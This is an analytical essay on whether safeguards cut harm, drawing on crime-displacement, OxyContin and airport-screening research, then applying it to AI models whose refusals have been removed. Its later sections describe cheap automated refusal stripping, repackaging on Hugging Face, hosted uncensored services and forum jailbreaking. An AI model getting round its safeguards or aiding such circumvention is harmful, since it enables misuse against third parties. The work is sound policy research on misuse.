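Most of these students, then, went without foreign news because they had little interest in it, at least at first, rather than because of the effort of getting round the firewall. When few people bypass a safeguard, it might be stopping people, or hardly anyone might be trying to get past it.

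Demand can change, however. Chen and Yang also sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by quizzes with $2.50 prizes for answers found in the New York Times's Chinese edition. The newsletters alone made little difference, but after the quiz prizes ended, students who had been offered them still spent 4.4 more minutes a week on the paper's site than students who had received only the free tool. At the end of the experiment, about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

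A sudden block can lead people to look for ways around it even when nobody offers them a reward. In late September 2014 the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which had worked normally until then. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that by 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs. At one point on 29 September, users of one discussion forum were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

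Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts, who found that blocking Instagram increased demand for VPNs, and that people then used them to visit other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time. An account from the Open Technology Fund, which supports work against internet censorship, points out that Instagram's users could have got a VPN at any time before the block, but did so only when they lost something they were used to having. The VPNs they downloaded to keep using Instagram also gave them access to Facebook and Wikipedia.

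The students and the Instagram users faced the same firewall, and the students even had a free tool for getting past it. The main difference seems to be habit. People have little reason to learn a way round a block on a site they have never used. When a government cuts off a site that many people visit every day, they all have a reason to learn at once, and they teach each other. Not everyone will bother, so a sudden block can reduce use of that site while increasing use of others that the government blocked years before.

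Blocking a site can also increase interest in it. China blocked The Economist in April 2016, during Chen and Yang's experiment, after the magazine covered the repressive policies of the country's leaders. Students in the study who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the magazine's site afterwards. An outside event may also increase demand for blocked content, as Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*.

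People may be learning to get around the American age checks in the same way. An analysis from the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that searches for VPNs jumped after the laws and stayed higher for about 20 weeks. People may have kept using VPNs after searches declined, because someone who has installed one no longer needs to search for it.

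## How a safeguard can stop many attempts and still not cut harm

A blocked website can lose most of its visitors while total viewing of such sites hardly changes. The same problem arises with any safeguard that leaves alternatives open. Whether it reduces harm depends on what people do after it stops them, and on how harmful that is.

### The arithmetic

Suppose people intend to commit N harmful acts, each of which would do h units of harm, and a safeguard stops a share b of them. Some of the people it stops, a share s, switch to an alternative that does k units of harm per act. The harm prevented is then:

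N × b × (h − s × k)

Each act the safeguard stops saves h units of harm, but switching adds back s × k units on average.

In an invented example, 1,000 people each intend one act that would do 0.5 units of harm, for a total of 500 units. A safeguard stops 40 percent of them, preventing 400 acts that would have done 200 units. If 30 percent of the people it stops switch to something that does 0.2 units per act, they add back 24 units of harm, so the safeguard prevents 176 overall. If 80 percent switch to something that does 0.7 units, they add back 224, and total harm rises by 24 even though the safeguard still stopped 400 acts.

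A safeguard therefore helps only if s × k is less than h. The share of acts it stops affects the size of its effect, but not whether it reduces or increases harm. When the alternative is no worse than the original act, switching can cancel the benefit but can't increase harm, even if everyone switches. When the alternative is worse, the safeguard breaks even at s = h ÷ k, which is about 71 percent in the second example.

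h should be the average harm of the acts that the safeguard stops, which may be much lower than the average for all acts. If casual misusers would have committed those 400 acts, and each act would have caused only 0.1 units of harm, the safeguard could prevent at most 40 of the 500 units.

The formula also assumes that the safeguard affects only the people it stops. Diffusion of benefits would make the true result better than the formula suggests. The result would be worse if the safeguard made other people careless, or if those who switched created a market that drew in new people.

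### What reviews of displacement have found

Criminologists have mostly studied displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the best-known review, covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits, or allowed the reviewers to look. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, which gave more than 570 observations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, breaks the results down by type.

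| Where the crime might have moved | Number of checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Evaluators found diffusion more often than displacement only for movement to another place, which made up nearly half of the checks in the bottom row. People often cite that row as evidence that displacement and diffusion are equally common, but across the other four types together, evaluators found displacement in 28 percent of checks and diffusion in 17 percent. The result for places is therefore a poor guide to how often people switch methods or targets.

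These percentages are based on two reviewers' judgments of whether the evidence in each evaluation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so they also don't measure s. A finding of displacement in 26 percent of checks doesn't mean that 26 percent of the prevented crimes moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide, and reports that where displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains.

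*Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), similarly found that displacement was "far from inevitable" when police concentrated on particular areas, and that a spread of benefits to nearby areas seemed more likely. In most of the projects, crime also fell in the surrounding area, though the reviewers couldn't test this result statistically.

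Displacement is hard to measure because researchers have to guess where the crime went. Suppose a project prevents 100 burglaries in one neighbourhood and the burglars commit 50 more across the rest of the city, which normally has 5,000 a year. Burglaries outside the neighbourhood rise by only 1 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the burglars take up shoplifting instead, a study of burglary will miss it. A wider search finds more of the displaced crime but also picks up more unrelated changes. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review, looked for studies covering areas larger than a few troublesome streets and found 43, none of them a randomised experiment.

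Studies often don't check whether people stopped by a safeguard found another way. Only about half of the roughly 200 crime-prevention evaluations available to Guerette and Bowers allowed such a check. Lester acknowledges that none of his own studies tracking gun availability and gun suicide over time examined whether people had switched methods.

Still, the reviews are good evidence against the old assumption that all prevented crime moves elsewhere. They provide much less evidence about k, because studies that count crimes give a burglary and a robbery equal weight. That matters because, when immobilisers stopped thieves from starting cars without the key, some broke into the owners' houses to get it.

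### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. Crushing an original pill released the whole dose at once, and many people who misused the drug crushed the pills to snort or inject them. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pills and replaced them with a version that turned gummy when crushed.

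People could still misuse the new pills by swallowing too many. Some found ways to defeat the new formulation and shared them online, but these methods took so much time and effort that most users probably didn't try them.

The new pill worked as an obstacle. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that the share of Americans who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin, which had changed little for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

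Alpert and colleagues compared states to find out whether the two trends were connected. Before 2010, the rate of OxyContin misuse ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island and had almost no relation to heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been most common. Each additional percentage point of misuse before 2010 was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013.

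Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict this rise, which suggests that the cause was specific to OxyContin. The result also held without Florida, where the authorities were closing clinics that sold opioids freely. The researchers estimated that without the new pill, heroin deaths would have risen by 21 percent between 2010 and 2013 instead of 101 percent. The 21 percent figure is for a hypothetical US state with no OxyContin misuse, so the difference is best treated as an upper limit on the pill's effect.

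Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that heroin deaths broke from their earlier trend in September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising at about the same time, while none of the seven other opioids they checked showed a similar downturn.

They also divided the states by oxycodone use and by heroin availability, which they estimated from earlier heroin deaths. After 2010, growth in combined deaths from opioids and heroin slowed in states with high oxycodone use and little heroin, but not in states where both were common. The pill was the same everywhere, so this is fairly direct evidence that its effect depended on how easily people could switch to heroin.

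In their national analysis, Evans and colleagues could not rule out either one-for-one replacement of opioid deaths by heroin deaths or a modest net benefit. Their conclusion that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death" is therefore stronger than their results support. Alpert and colleagues also found no net fall in overdose deaths, but their estimates were imprecise too.

Evans and colleagues give rough figures for h and k. They estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of people who use heroin. On those figures, deaths would rise if more than 30 percent of the people who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin.

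Estimates of how many did so vary enormously with the group of people studied:

- Evans and colleagues assume that at most 10 percent of recreational painkiller users move to heroin in a given year. With so little switching, the new pill should have saved lives, and they estimate that it might eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year.
- Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users, drawn from people in drug treatment. A third had replaced OxyContin with another drug, and 70 percent of those had chosen heroin. Only 3 percent had stopped misusing drugs. This implies that around two-thirds of those who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin, more than twice the break-even share.

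People in treatment are more heavily addicted than most users, so the survey probably overstates switching among users as a whole. But the new pill was most likely to stop people who crushed and injected pills, and they were probably more like the patients in the survey than like someone who occasionally took a friend's painkillers. The break-even share may be too low, because surveys miss many heroin users and so make heroin look deadlier per user than it is.

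Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states until 2017 and found that total overdose deaths had grown faster in those with more OxyContin misuse before 2010. A state with misuse one standard deviation above the average had about 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 than it would otherwise have had. Most of the increase involved fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. Many people had expected deaths to fall eventually, because fewer people should become addicted in the first place if a pill is harder to misuse.

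Powell and Pacula's explanation is that people who switched away from OxyContin enlarged the illegal market, and dealers then began mixing cheap fentanyl into heroin and perhaps cocaine. If that is right, the new pill contributed to the deaths of people who had never used OxyContin, and the formula doesn't count them. They also found no sign that fewer people were becoming addicted. First-time admissions to treatment for heroin rose in the more affected states. But the drug market had changed a great deal by 2017, which makes it harder to attribute differences between states to one decision made seven years earlier.

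Other researchers dispute how much the new pill contributed to the rise in heroin use, partly because use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that this earlier growth doesn't explain why deaths began to climb so steeply at that point.

Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, using data from West Virginia. Most opioid tablets shipped there were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, another opioid, so people who gave up OxyContin had plenty of other pills available. The shift from deaths involving prescription opioids to deaths involving illegal ones matched the peak in tablet shipments, in the third quarter of 2011, better than it matched the arrival of the new pill a year earlier.

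That result covers one state and depends on the measure of supply. When the researchers measured shipments by total strength instead of the number of tablets, the peak in supply came at the end of 2012 and fitted the data worse than the introduction of the new pill did. But Lundstrom and colleagues also cite a national analysis by Zhang and Guth, which found that most people who had misused OxyContin moved to generic oxycodone. Zhang and Guth put the start of the rise in illegal opioid deaths almost two years after the new pill, which is hard to reconcile with the break that Evans and colleagues found in September 2010.

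If the critics are right, the new pill is less harmful but not much more useful. If most people switched to generic pills that were about as dangerous, then s was high, k was close to h, and the benefit was small. Abuse-deterrent versions made up only 2 percent of American opioid prescriptions by 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). British car thieves in the early 1970s were in a similar position, because they could still choose from many cars without steering locks.

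The same article reports that a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration agreed in September 2020 that the new pill had reduced snorting and injecting. But the panel overwhelmingly found no clear evidence that it had reduced overdoses or overall misuse. Purdue called the change a "meaningful incremental improvement". Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says* reports that one of the company's studies had found 27 percent less OxyContin misuse among 63,528 people entering treatment. The panel's chair suggested that a general decline in opioid use might explain such trends.

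The new pill probably pushed some people to heroin, judging by the timing and the comparison between states, but researchers still disagree about how many. Although it made OxyContin considerably harder to misuse, after more than a decade of research there is no good evidence that it reduced overdose deaths nationally.

### Metal detectors and terrorists

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 on hijackings and other attacks by transnational terrorists. It estimated how the different kinds of attack rose and fell in relation to each other, and tested whether each kind changed when a new policy began.

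Enders and Sandler found fewer hijackings and fewer incidents involving diplomats after airports installed metal detectors. But they also found more assassinations, kidnappings, and sieges in which attackers held hostages inside a building.

Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that terrorist groups have limited money and people and, like businesses, try to get the most out of them. When one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they put what they have into a similar one. On this account, an airport safeguard changes which attack is the best use of a group's resources, but the group still has its members, weapons and aims. A short suicidal crisis, by contrast, may pass before the person finds another method.

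The results don't establish whether total harm rose or fell. A hijacking can endanger everyone on a plane, while an assassination may kill one person, so a count of attacks doesn't measure total harm. Sandler writes in an article from the US National Science Foundation that when terrorists avoided protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more deaths and injuries. In other cases, many small attacks could do less harm than the few large ones they replaced.

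The evidence that attackers switched to other methods is also weaker than the evidence that hijackings fell. Kidnappings and assassinations might have increased after 1973 for unrelated political reasons, and a statistical model can only partly account for this. A Public Safety Canada summary of a systematic review of counter-terrorism research reports an almost complete lack of high-quality evaluations. It reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings but describes displacement to other attacks only as a possibility.

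Many hijackers were not terrorists. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of hijackings with different motives, found that new attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints. Someone who gave up on hijacking a plane for money because he could no longer carry a gun on board would not have turned to political assassination. Enders and Sandler's figures cover only transnational terrorism, so they show how organised groups may have responded but leave out much of the benefit of stopping other hijackers.

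*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies (2023)* distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks require more resources or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill the attackers. Economists' concern that attackers will switch targets applies mainly to defensive measures that protect one kind of target. A measure that leaves a group with fewer people or less money should make all its attacks harder, though it may have other drawbacks.

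### Child-resistant caps and false security

In 1972 the US government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The main risk is that the caps make parents less careful. Switching is less of a concern, because a toddler who can't open a bottle is unlikely to plan another way of getting the tablets.

The economist Kip Viscusi argued that they did. Some parents might find the caps so awkward that they leave them off, which would lower b. Others might leave bottles within reach because they believe the caps are "child proof", which would raise N. Viscusi found that the rule had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning, and that children swallowed painkillers more often than the earlier trend predicted. If the caps made parents careless about medicines in general, this would be the reverse of a diffusion of benefits.

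People would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit of an effective cap. If caps stopped 40 percent of the children who got hold of a bottle, the number who did so would have to rise by two-thirds to return harm to its earlier level, all else equal. If caps stopped only 10 percent, a rise of 11 percent would be enough. False security is therefore most dangerous when a safeguard is weak but people believe it is strong.

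The evidence on deaths is much more favourable to the caps. *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates that the caps on aspirin and prescription medicines may have saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. Accidental child deaths of all kinds were falling over the same period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the caps' effect. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* says the analysis accounted for this decline, changes in how much of each medicine people used, and other influences on aspirin deaths.

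Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, later studied prescription medicines and also estimated that the caps had saved hundreds of lives. This calls for some caution because the commission was evaluating its own rule, and its estimate still depends on a projection of what would have happened without the caps. But Viscusi's finding about painkillers has a similar weakness. If families kept more kinds of painkiller at home, or reported more minor incidents to poison centres, recorded cases could have risen even if parents were as careful as before.

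The two sets of findings may also be compatible, because Viscusi counted poisonings and the commission counted deaths. A child who takes several minutes to open a child-resistant bottle might swallow two tablets before a parent arrives, instead of the twenty he would have had time to swallow with an ordinary cap. The number of poisonings would stay the same, but fewer children would die. Smaller paracetamol packs seem to have worked similarly, making overdoses smaller but not much rarer.

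Some parents probably became less careful, but child-resistant caps still seem to have saved lives. In 1989, 55 American children under five died from accidental poisoning with medicines or household chemicals, so the protection was far from complete.

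## How removed refusals spread to people who could not remove them

Everyone who wants more paracetamol than one pack holds has to visit a second shop. But once one person has removed a model's refusals, they can share the stripped model as a file that anyone can download. The Hyundai and Kia thefts came close to this because videos spread the technique, but each viewer still had to break into a car.

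Removing safeguards is also cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic that put the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If 1,000 people used the modified copy, that would be $1.20 each, but the producer usually pays the full cost and gives the copy away.

Once one person has removed a model's refusals, they can share the copy, and everyone else only has to find, install and run it. Car thieves, by contrast, each have to defeat a lock. For most would-be misusers, then, the refusals are no bigger an obstacle than getting a shared copy running. If a developer makes refusals ten times harder to remove, the cost of removing them rises to $12,000, but using a shared copy is no harder than before. The change might delay the first stripped copy, but it would prevent one only if nobody were willing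 to pay the $12,000.

### From the producer to the user

The most detailed map of how these copies spread is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese. They also went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026, which an AI model, GPT-5, then sorted:

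- 3,471 original stripped models
- 8,164 repackaged copies of stripped models
- 547 blends of a stripped model with other models
- 178 malicious datasets

GPT-5 rejected the other 30 percent as false matches. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgments, so its error rate is unknown. The figures also count Hugging Face pages, so a model that appears on two pages can be counted twice.

Producers and repackagers are mostly different people. A repackager compresses a model that somebody else has stripped of its refusals and converts it to a format that runs easily on a home computer. At least 1,055 accounts produced stripped models and at least 1,011 repackaged them, and only 24 percent of the producers did both. Most producers published a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the copies. The largest made 36 percent by itself. Its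 process is partly automated, and it has a public page where people can request conversions.

Until late 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of how these models are built. Then someone released a free program that automated it. Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

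The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, which would leave about 155 a month made in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. Production may already have been growing, or some producers may have used the program without mentioning it. About a fifth of originals come with no information on how their makers removed the refusals.

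Developers then build applications with stripped models. 10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended one. General chatbots made up 37 percent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. Some of these applications reach people who have never installed a model. For example, 110 mention the messaging service Telegram, where a user only has to message a bot.

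10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The collection included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 came from other categories.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower share. It identified 229 GitHub applications built on models without working safeguards. Two security professionals reviewed them by hand and classed only 14, or 6 percent, as malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and most of the other applications seemed to have benign purposes. The two studies used different search methods and criteria, so the true share could be well below 25 percent.

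Lin and colleagues also found 52 commercial websites that ran on such models. They classed 43 as malicious, mainly for sexual role-play, although ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and had renamed its models so that customers couldn't easily tell where they came from. These customers bypassed the models' refusals without having to know that anyone had removed them.

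### Applications grew before the surge in supply

10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on stripped models began to increase faster in mid-2025, several months before the surge in stripped models that followed automatic removal. Programmers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This timing suggests that the number of stripped models did not determine how much people used them.

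10a Labs links the spread of models with their refusals removed to a popular registry, a kind of app store for models, which by then let users install one with a single command. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention this registry, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of these models powers 30 percent of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it ready to install.

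Another producer's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 repackaged copies, but only 109 applications used that producer's models. This also suggests that supply matters less than easy installation. But a count of applications gives an abandoned project the same weight as a program that thousands of people use, and these 109 were unusually popular, with more than a third of all the stars that GitHub users had given to the 1,643 applications.

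The evidence for the registry's role rests mostly on timing. AI coding tools were also improving quickly in 2025, so programmers may have been producing more applications of every kind. 10a Labs gives no figures for applications built on ordinary models, which would have been a useful comparison.

Thousands of models with their refusals removed, including copies, were already free to download in early 2025, but many programmers apparently didn't build on them until installation became easier. Convenience seems to determine whether people use these models even after someone else has removed the safeguard. This modestly supports the idea that small obstacles matter, though many of these programmers were probably hobbyists with no interest in doing harm.

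This evidence supports refusal training less strongly, because the obstacle that mattered was installation. A developer who trains a model to refuse has little control over how hard installation is. The people who run registries and hosting sites have more, as do the few account holders who do most of the repackaging.

Hosting sites have used this control unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later, another of the maker's stripped versions of GLM-5.3 was still on the site. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is unclear whether that covers a model that simply never refuses.

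Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, described the difference between F and d when he told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that doing so is different from offering the results to everyone.

Taking down an original model does little once copies exist. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other platforms. Taking down an account that repackages models removes more copies at once. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest repackaging account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 copies, or 11 percent of the total. 10a Labs says that copies of these models remain elsewhere, but doesn't report how many. Much of the repackaging is automated, so another account could take over.

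### How many stripped models there are

Published counts differ widely in what they include. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", but also for "roleplay", which may have brought in some models whose refusals nobody had removed. Two 2026 sources counted only models labelled "abliterated": Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from the American broadcaster NPR, and Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, a French web developer's blog post.

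| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Around March 2025 | Models without working safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Pages matching a list of terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals and repackaged copies | 11,635 |
| Michigan Public | Spring 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
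| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three similar tags | Over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | 8,159 |

The best evidence of growth comes from counts of models with the same label, not from reading these figures top to bottom as a trend. According to Michigan Public, there were about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024. By 2026 there were more than ten times as many. Part of that increase must be copies, which made up about 70 percent of the models in 10a Labs' count and three-quarters of those in Lin and colleagues' count.

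Download counts may not be a much better guide to how much people use these models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for his 8,608 pages, about 60 percent of them for models from five accounts. At the time, one popular ordinary model had 38.4 million downloads by itself. Lin and colleagues report higher figures, partly because they include original models that developers had never trained to refuse, one of which had nearly 20 million downloads.

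Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download each one. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again every time, while someone else can download it once and serve it to thousands of people through a website. Sokhansanj had no download figures for about a tenth of the models he studied, and none of these counts include copies that people pass on privately.

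It is also unclear which versions people choose. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed copies made up nearly half of the pages but only about a tenth of tracked downloads, which would be odd if people relied on repackaging to use these models. But the account that 10a Labs ranks as the largest repackager had 9.2 million of the 43.1 million downloads in his data, more than a fifth. These findings are hard to reconcile, and the figures for compressed copies depend on labels that are often missing or wrong.

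Downloads also don't show what people intend to do with a model. The people who download models with their refusals removed include security researchers, writers of erotic fiction and people who find ordinary refusals annoying. Michigan Public could offer only anecdotes about misuse, because developers can't monitor models that run on users' own computers.

### What it still costs to use one

The first obstacle is finding a copy that works. A person has to know that stripped models exist and what to search for, which may be enough to stop somebody acting on impulse. Someone who knows this can find thousands, but their quality varies. Sokhansanj put 50 harmful requests to 20 stripped models, which complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for five unmodified models. The models in Lin and colleagues' sample answered 69 percent of harmful requests. A user may therefore have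 to try a few models before finding one that reliably answers.

Some copies of models with refusals removed are also faulty. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that one widely used producer had packaged such a model with an outdated settings file, which garbled the instructions the model received. The model still ran, so an ordinary user might never have noticed.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the best models than for small ones. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters, and models that size fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Guézennec describes running stripped models on a PC with half the graphics memory such a card usually has. The largest open-weight models need far more expensive machines, though developers often also release smaller versions. According to jyn's *a year to fix security*, the smaller version of GLM-5.3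 can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

Removing refusals can also change a model's behavior in other ways. Fafuła tested this with 21,600 predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week. For each of two models, he gave the same evidence to the original and to a version with refusals removed, then compared their predictions. None of the models refused this task, so any difference was a side effect of the removal.

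The stripped versions predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points for one model and 7 for the other. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. Stated confidence rose in one model and fell slightly in the other. Both still followed instructions about as well as before, except that one gave somewhat fewer specific answers about what would change its decision.

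This is a fairly small drawback for someone misusing the model. No version could predict share prices, so the test can't show whether removing refusals makes a model worse at tasks it was good at. Sokhansanj found that about 3 percent of responses from models with refusals removed were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none. A more optimistic model might mislead someone who can't check its advice, which could matter for a difficult and dangerous task, but nobody has tested that here.

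The last drawback is having to use a model that is behind the best closed ones. This drawback is now small for people who can run the largest open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that the best of them was 93 days behind. The gap is wider for cyberattacks. On an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

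Even a delay of that length may not keep a dangerous ability out of reach for long. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code in 50 of 410 attempts, and the Anthropic model did so in 56.

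Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government assessment also rated GLM-5.3 highly. Fasano's team found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, so many users wouldn't need a copy with its refusals removed.

The models that fit on a cheap computer are much weaker than the best open-weight ones, so a person at home usually has to choose between paying for better hardware and using a weaker model. Someone with a gaming PC is therefore more than 93 days behind.

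### Paying someone else to run it

Hosted services remove that trade-off by running a large stripped model on their own computers, so the customer needs only an account. In October 2025, Sokhansanj looked through 529 models on a major site that sells access to AI models and found only one stripped model.

The market developed quickly after that. Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a "dark economy" would form around serving powerful open-weight models to attackers, as one has around malware and stolen passwords. He thought this would remove the technical obstacles for many attackers.

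Some companies now openly sell access to models with their refusals removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Californian startup that began selling access to such a version of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, about a month after the original's release. The startup markets it for offensive cybersecurity and for testing other AI systems, work that security professionals also do legitimately. 10a Labs describes another company that commissioned its own stripped model and charges $0.20 per million input tokens, or several novels' worth of text. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of that model, so people other than the company's customers also benefited.

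A hosted service can put some safeguards back. Gizmodo reports that the startup's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the startup doesn't offer the weights for download, so customers can't remove these limits the way it removed Z.ai's.

The service can also record what its customers ask and close their accounts. This might deter some people, as Caller ID deterred obscene callers, but only if the company wants to find misusers. 10a Labs found at least one clone of a chatbot sold to criminals among the 77 GitHub applications that used the other company's service or its commissioned model.

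## What misusers do when a model refuses

Stripped models are easy to find, and some companies now sell access to them, but that doesn't show how many people look for one after a model refuses. They might instead reword the request, try another ordinary model or give up. Researchers can rarely watch this happen, so they rely on what criminals write to each other, chat logs that hackers have exposed by mistake, and tests in which researchers play the misuser.

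Most of this evidence concerns closed models, whose developers can block a bypass once it becomes known. Refusals may therefore delay people for longer on closed models than on open-weight ones.

### Talk on cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studies how people on cybercrime forums discuss AI. The researchers searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, for AI terms and product names, and found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They used software to sort the discussions by topic, and two of them analysed 3,203 discussions closely. One of the two also read more than 20,000 others. The team later added a smaller sample that runs to 10 July 2026.

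Until late 2024, sellers on most major forums advertised "dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had extra training for crime and no guardrails such as refusals. Many forum users asked for free access or speculated about how these tools would change hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used one to learn or to build a working tool. The apparent developers of one well-known service eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They added that anyone could get the same results by running the same open model or bypassing ChatGPT's refusals.

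Forum users then focused on bypassing mainstream chatbots' refusals. This worked well at first, but from late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

Some turned to open models they could run offline. A bypass that works on a downloaded model keeps working, because the developer can't update a file on someone else's computer. But forum users described these models as slow, demanding on hardware and much less useful than the closed ones.

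Hughes and colleagues concluded that even guardrails that are fairly easy to bypass add enough friction to hold back large-scale use by beginners. They don't think guardrails can deter motivated attackers.

That conclusion supports refusals on closed models more than on open-weight ones. The people who went offline already had a reliable way past the refusals, but weak, slow models held them back. Refusals on closed models may have done some good by pushing people towards worse tools, but that benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

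Beginners also had limited use for AI because the forums already offered ready-made scripts, which worked better than code that a beginner had got a chatbot to write and couldn't fix. Skilled users mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, which models rarely refuse. Lack of interest therefore probably explains some of the low uptake, as it did among the Beijing students who never activated a free tool for getting round the firewall.

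In the newer data, forum users began using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale from January 2026, again mostly for routine work. They were still looking for bypasses, and the methods they shared had become more elaborate, apparently because the AI companies were blocking the simple ones. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise.

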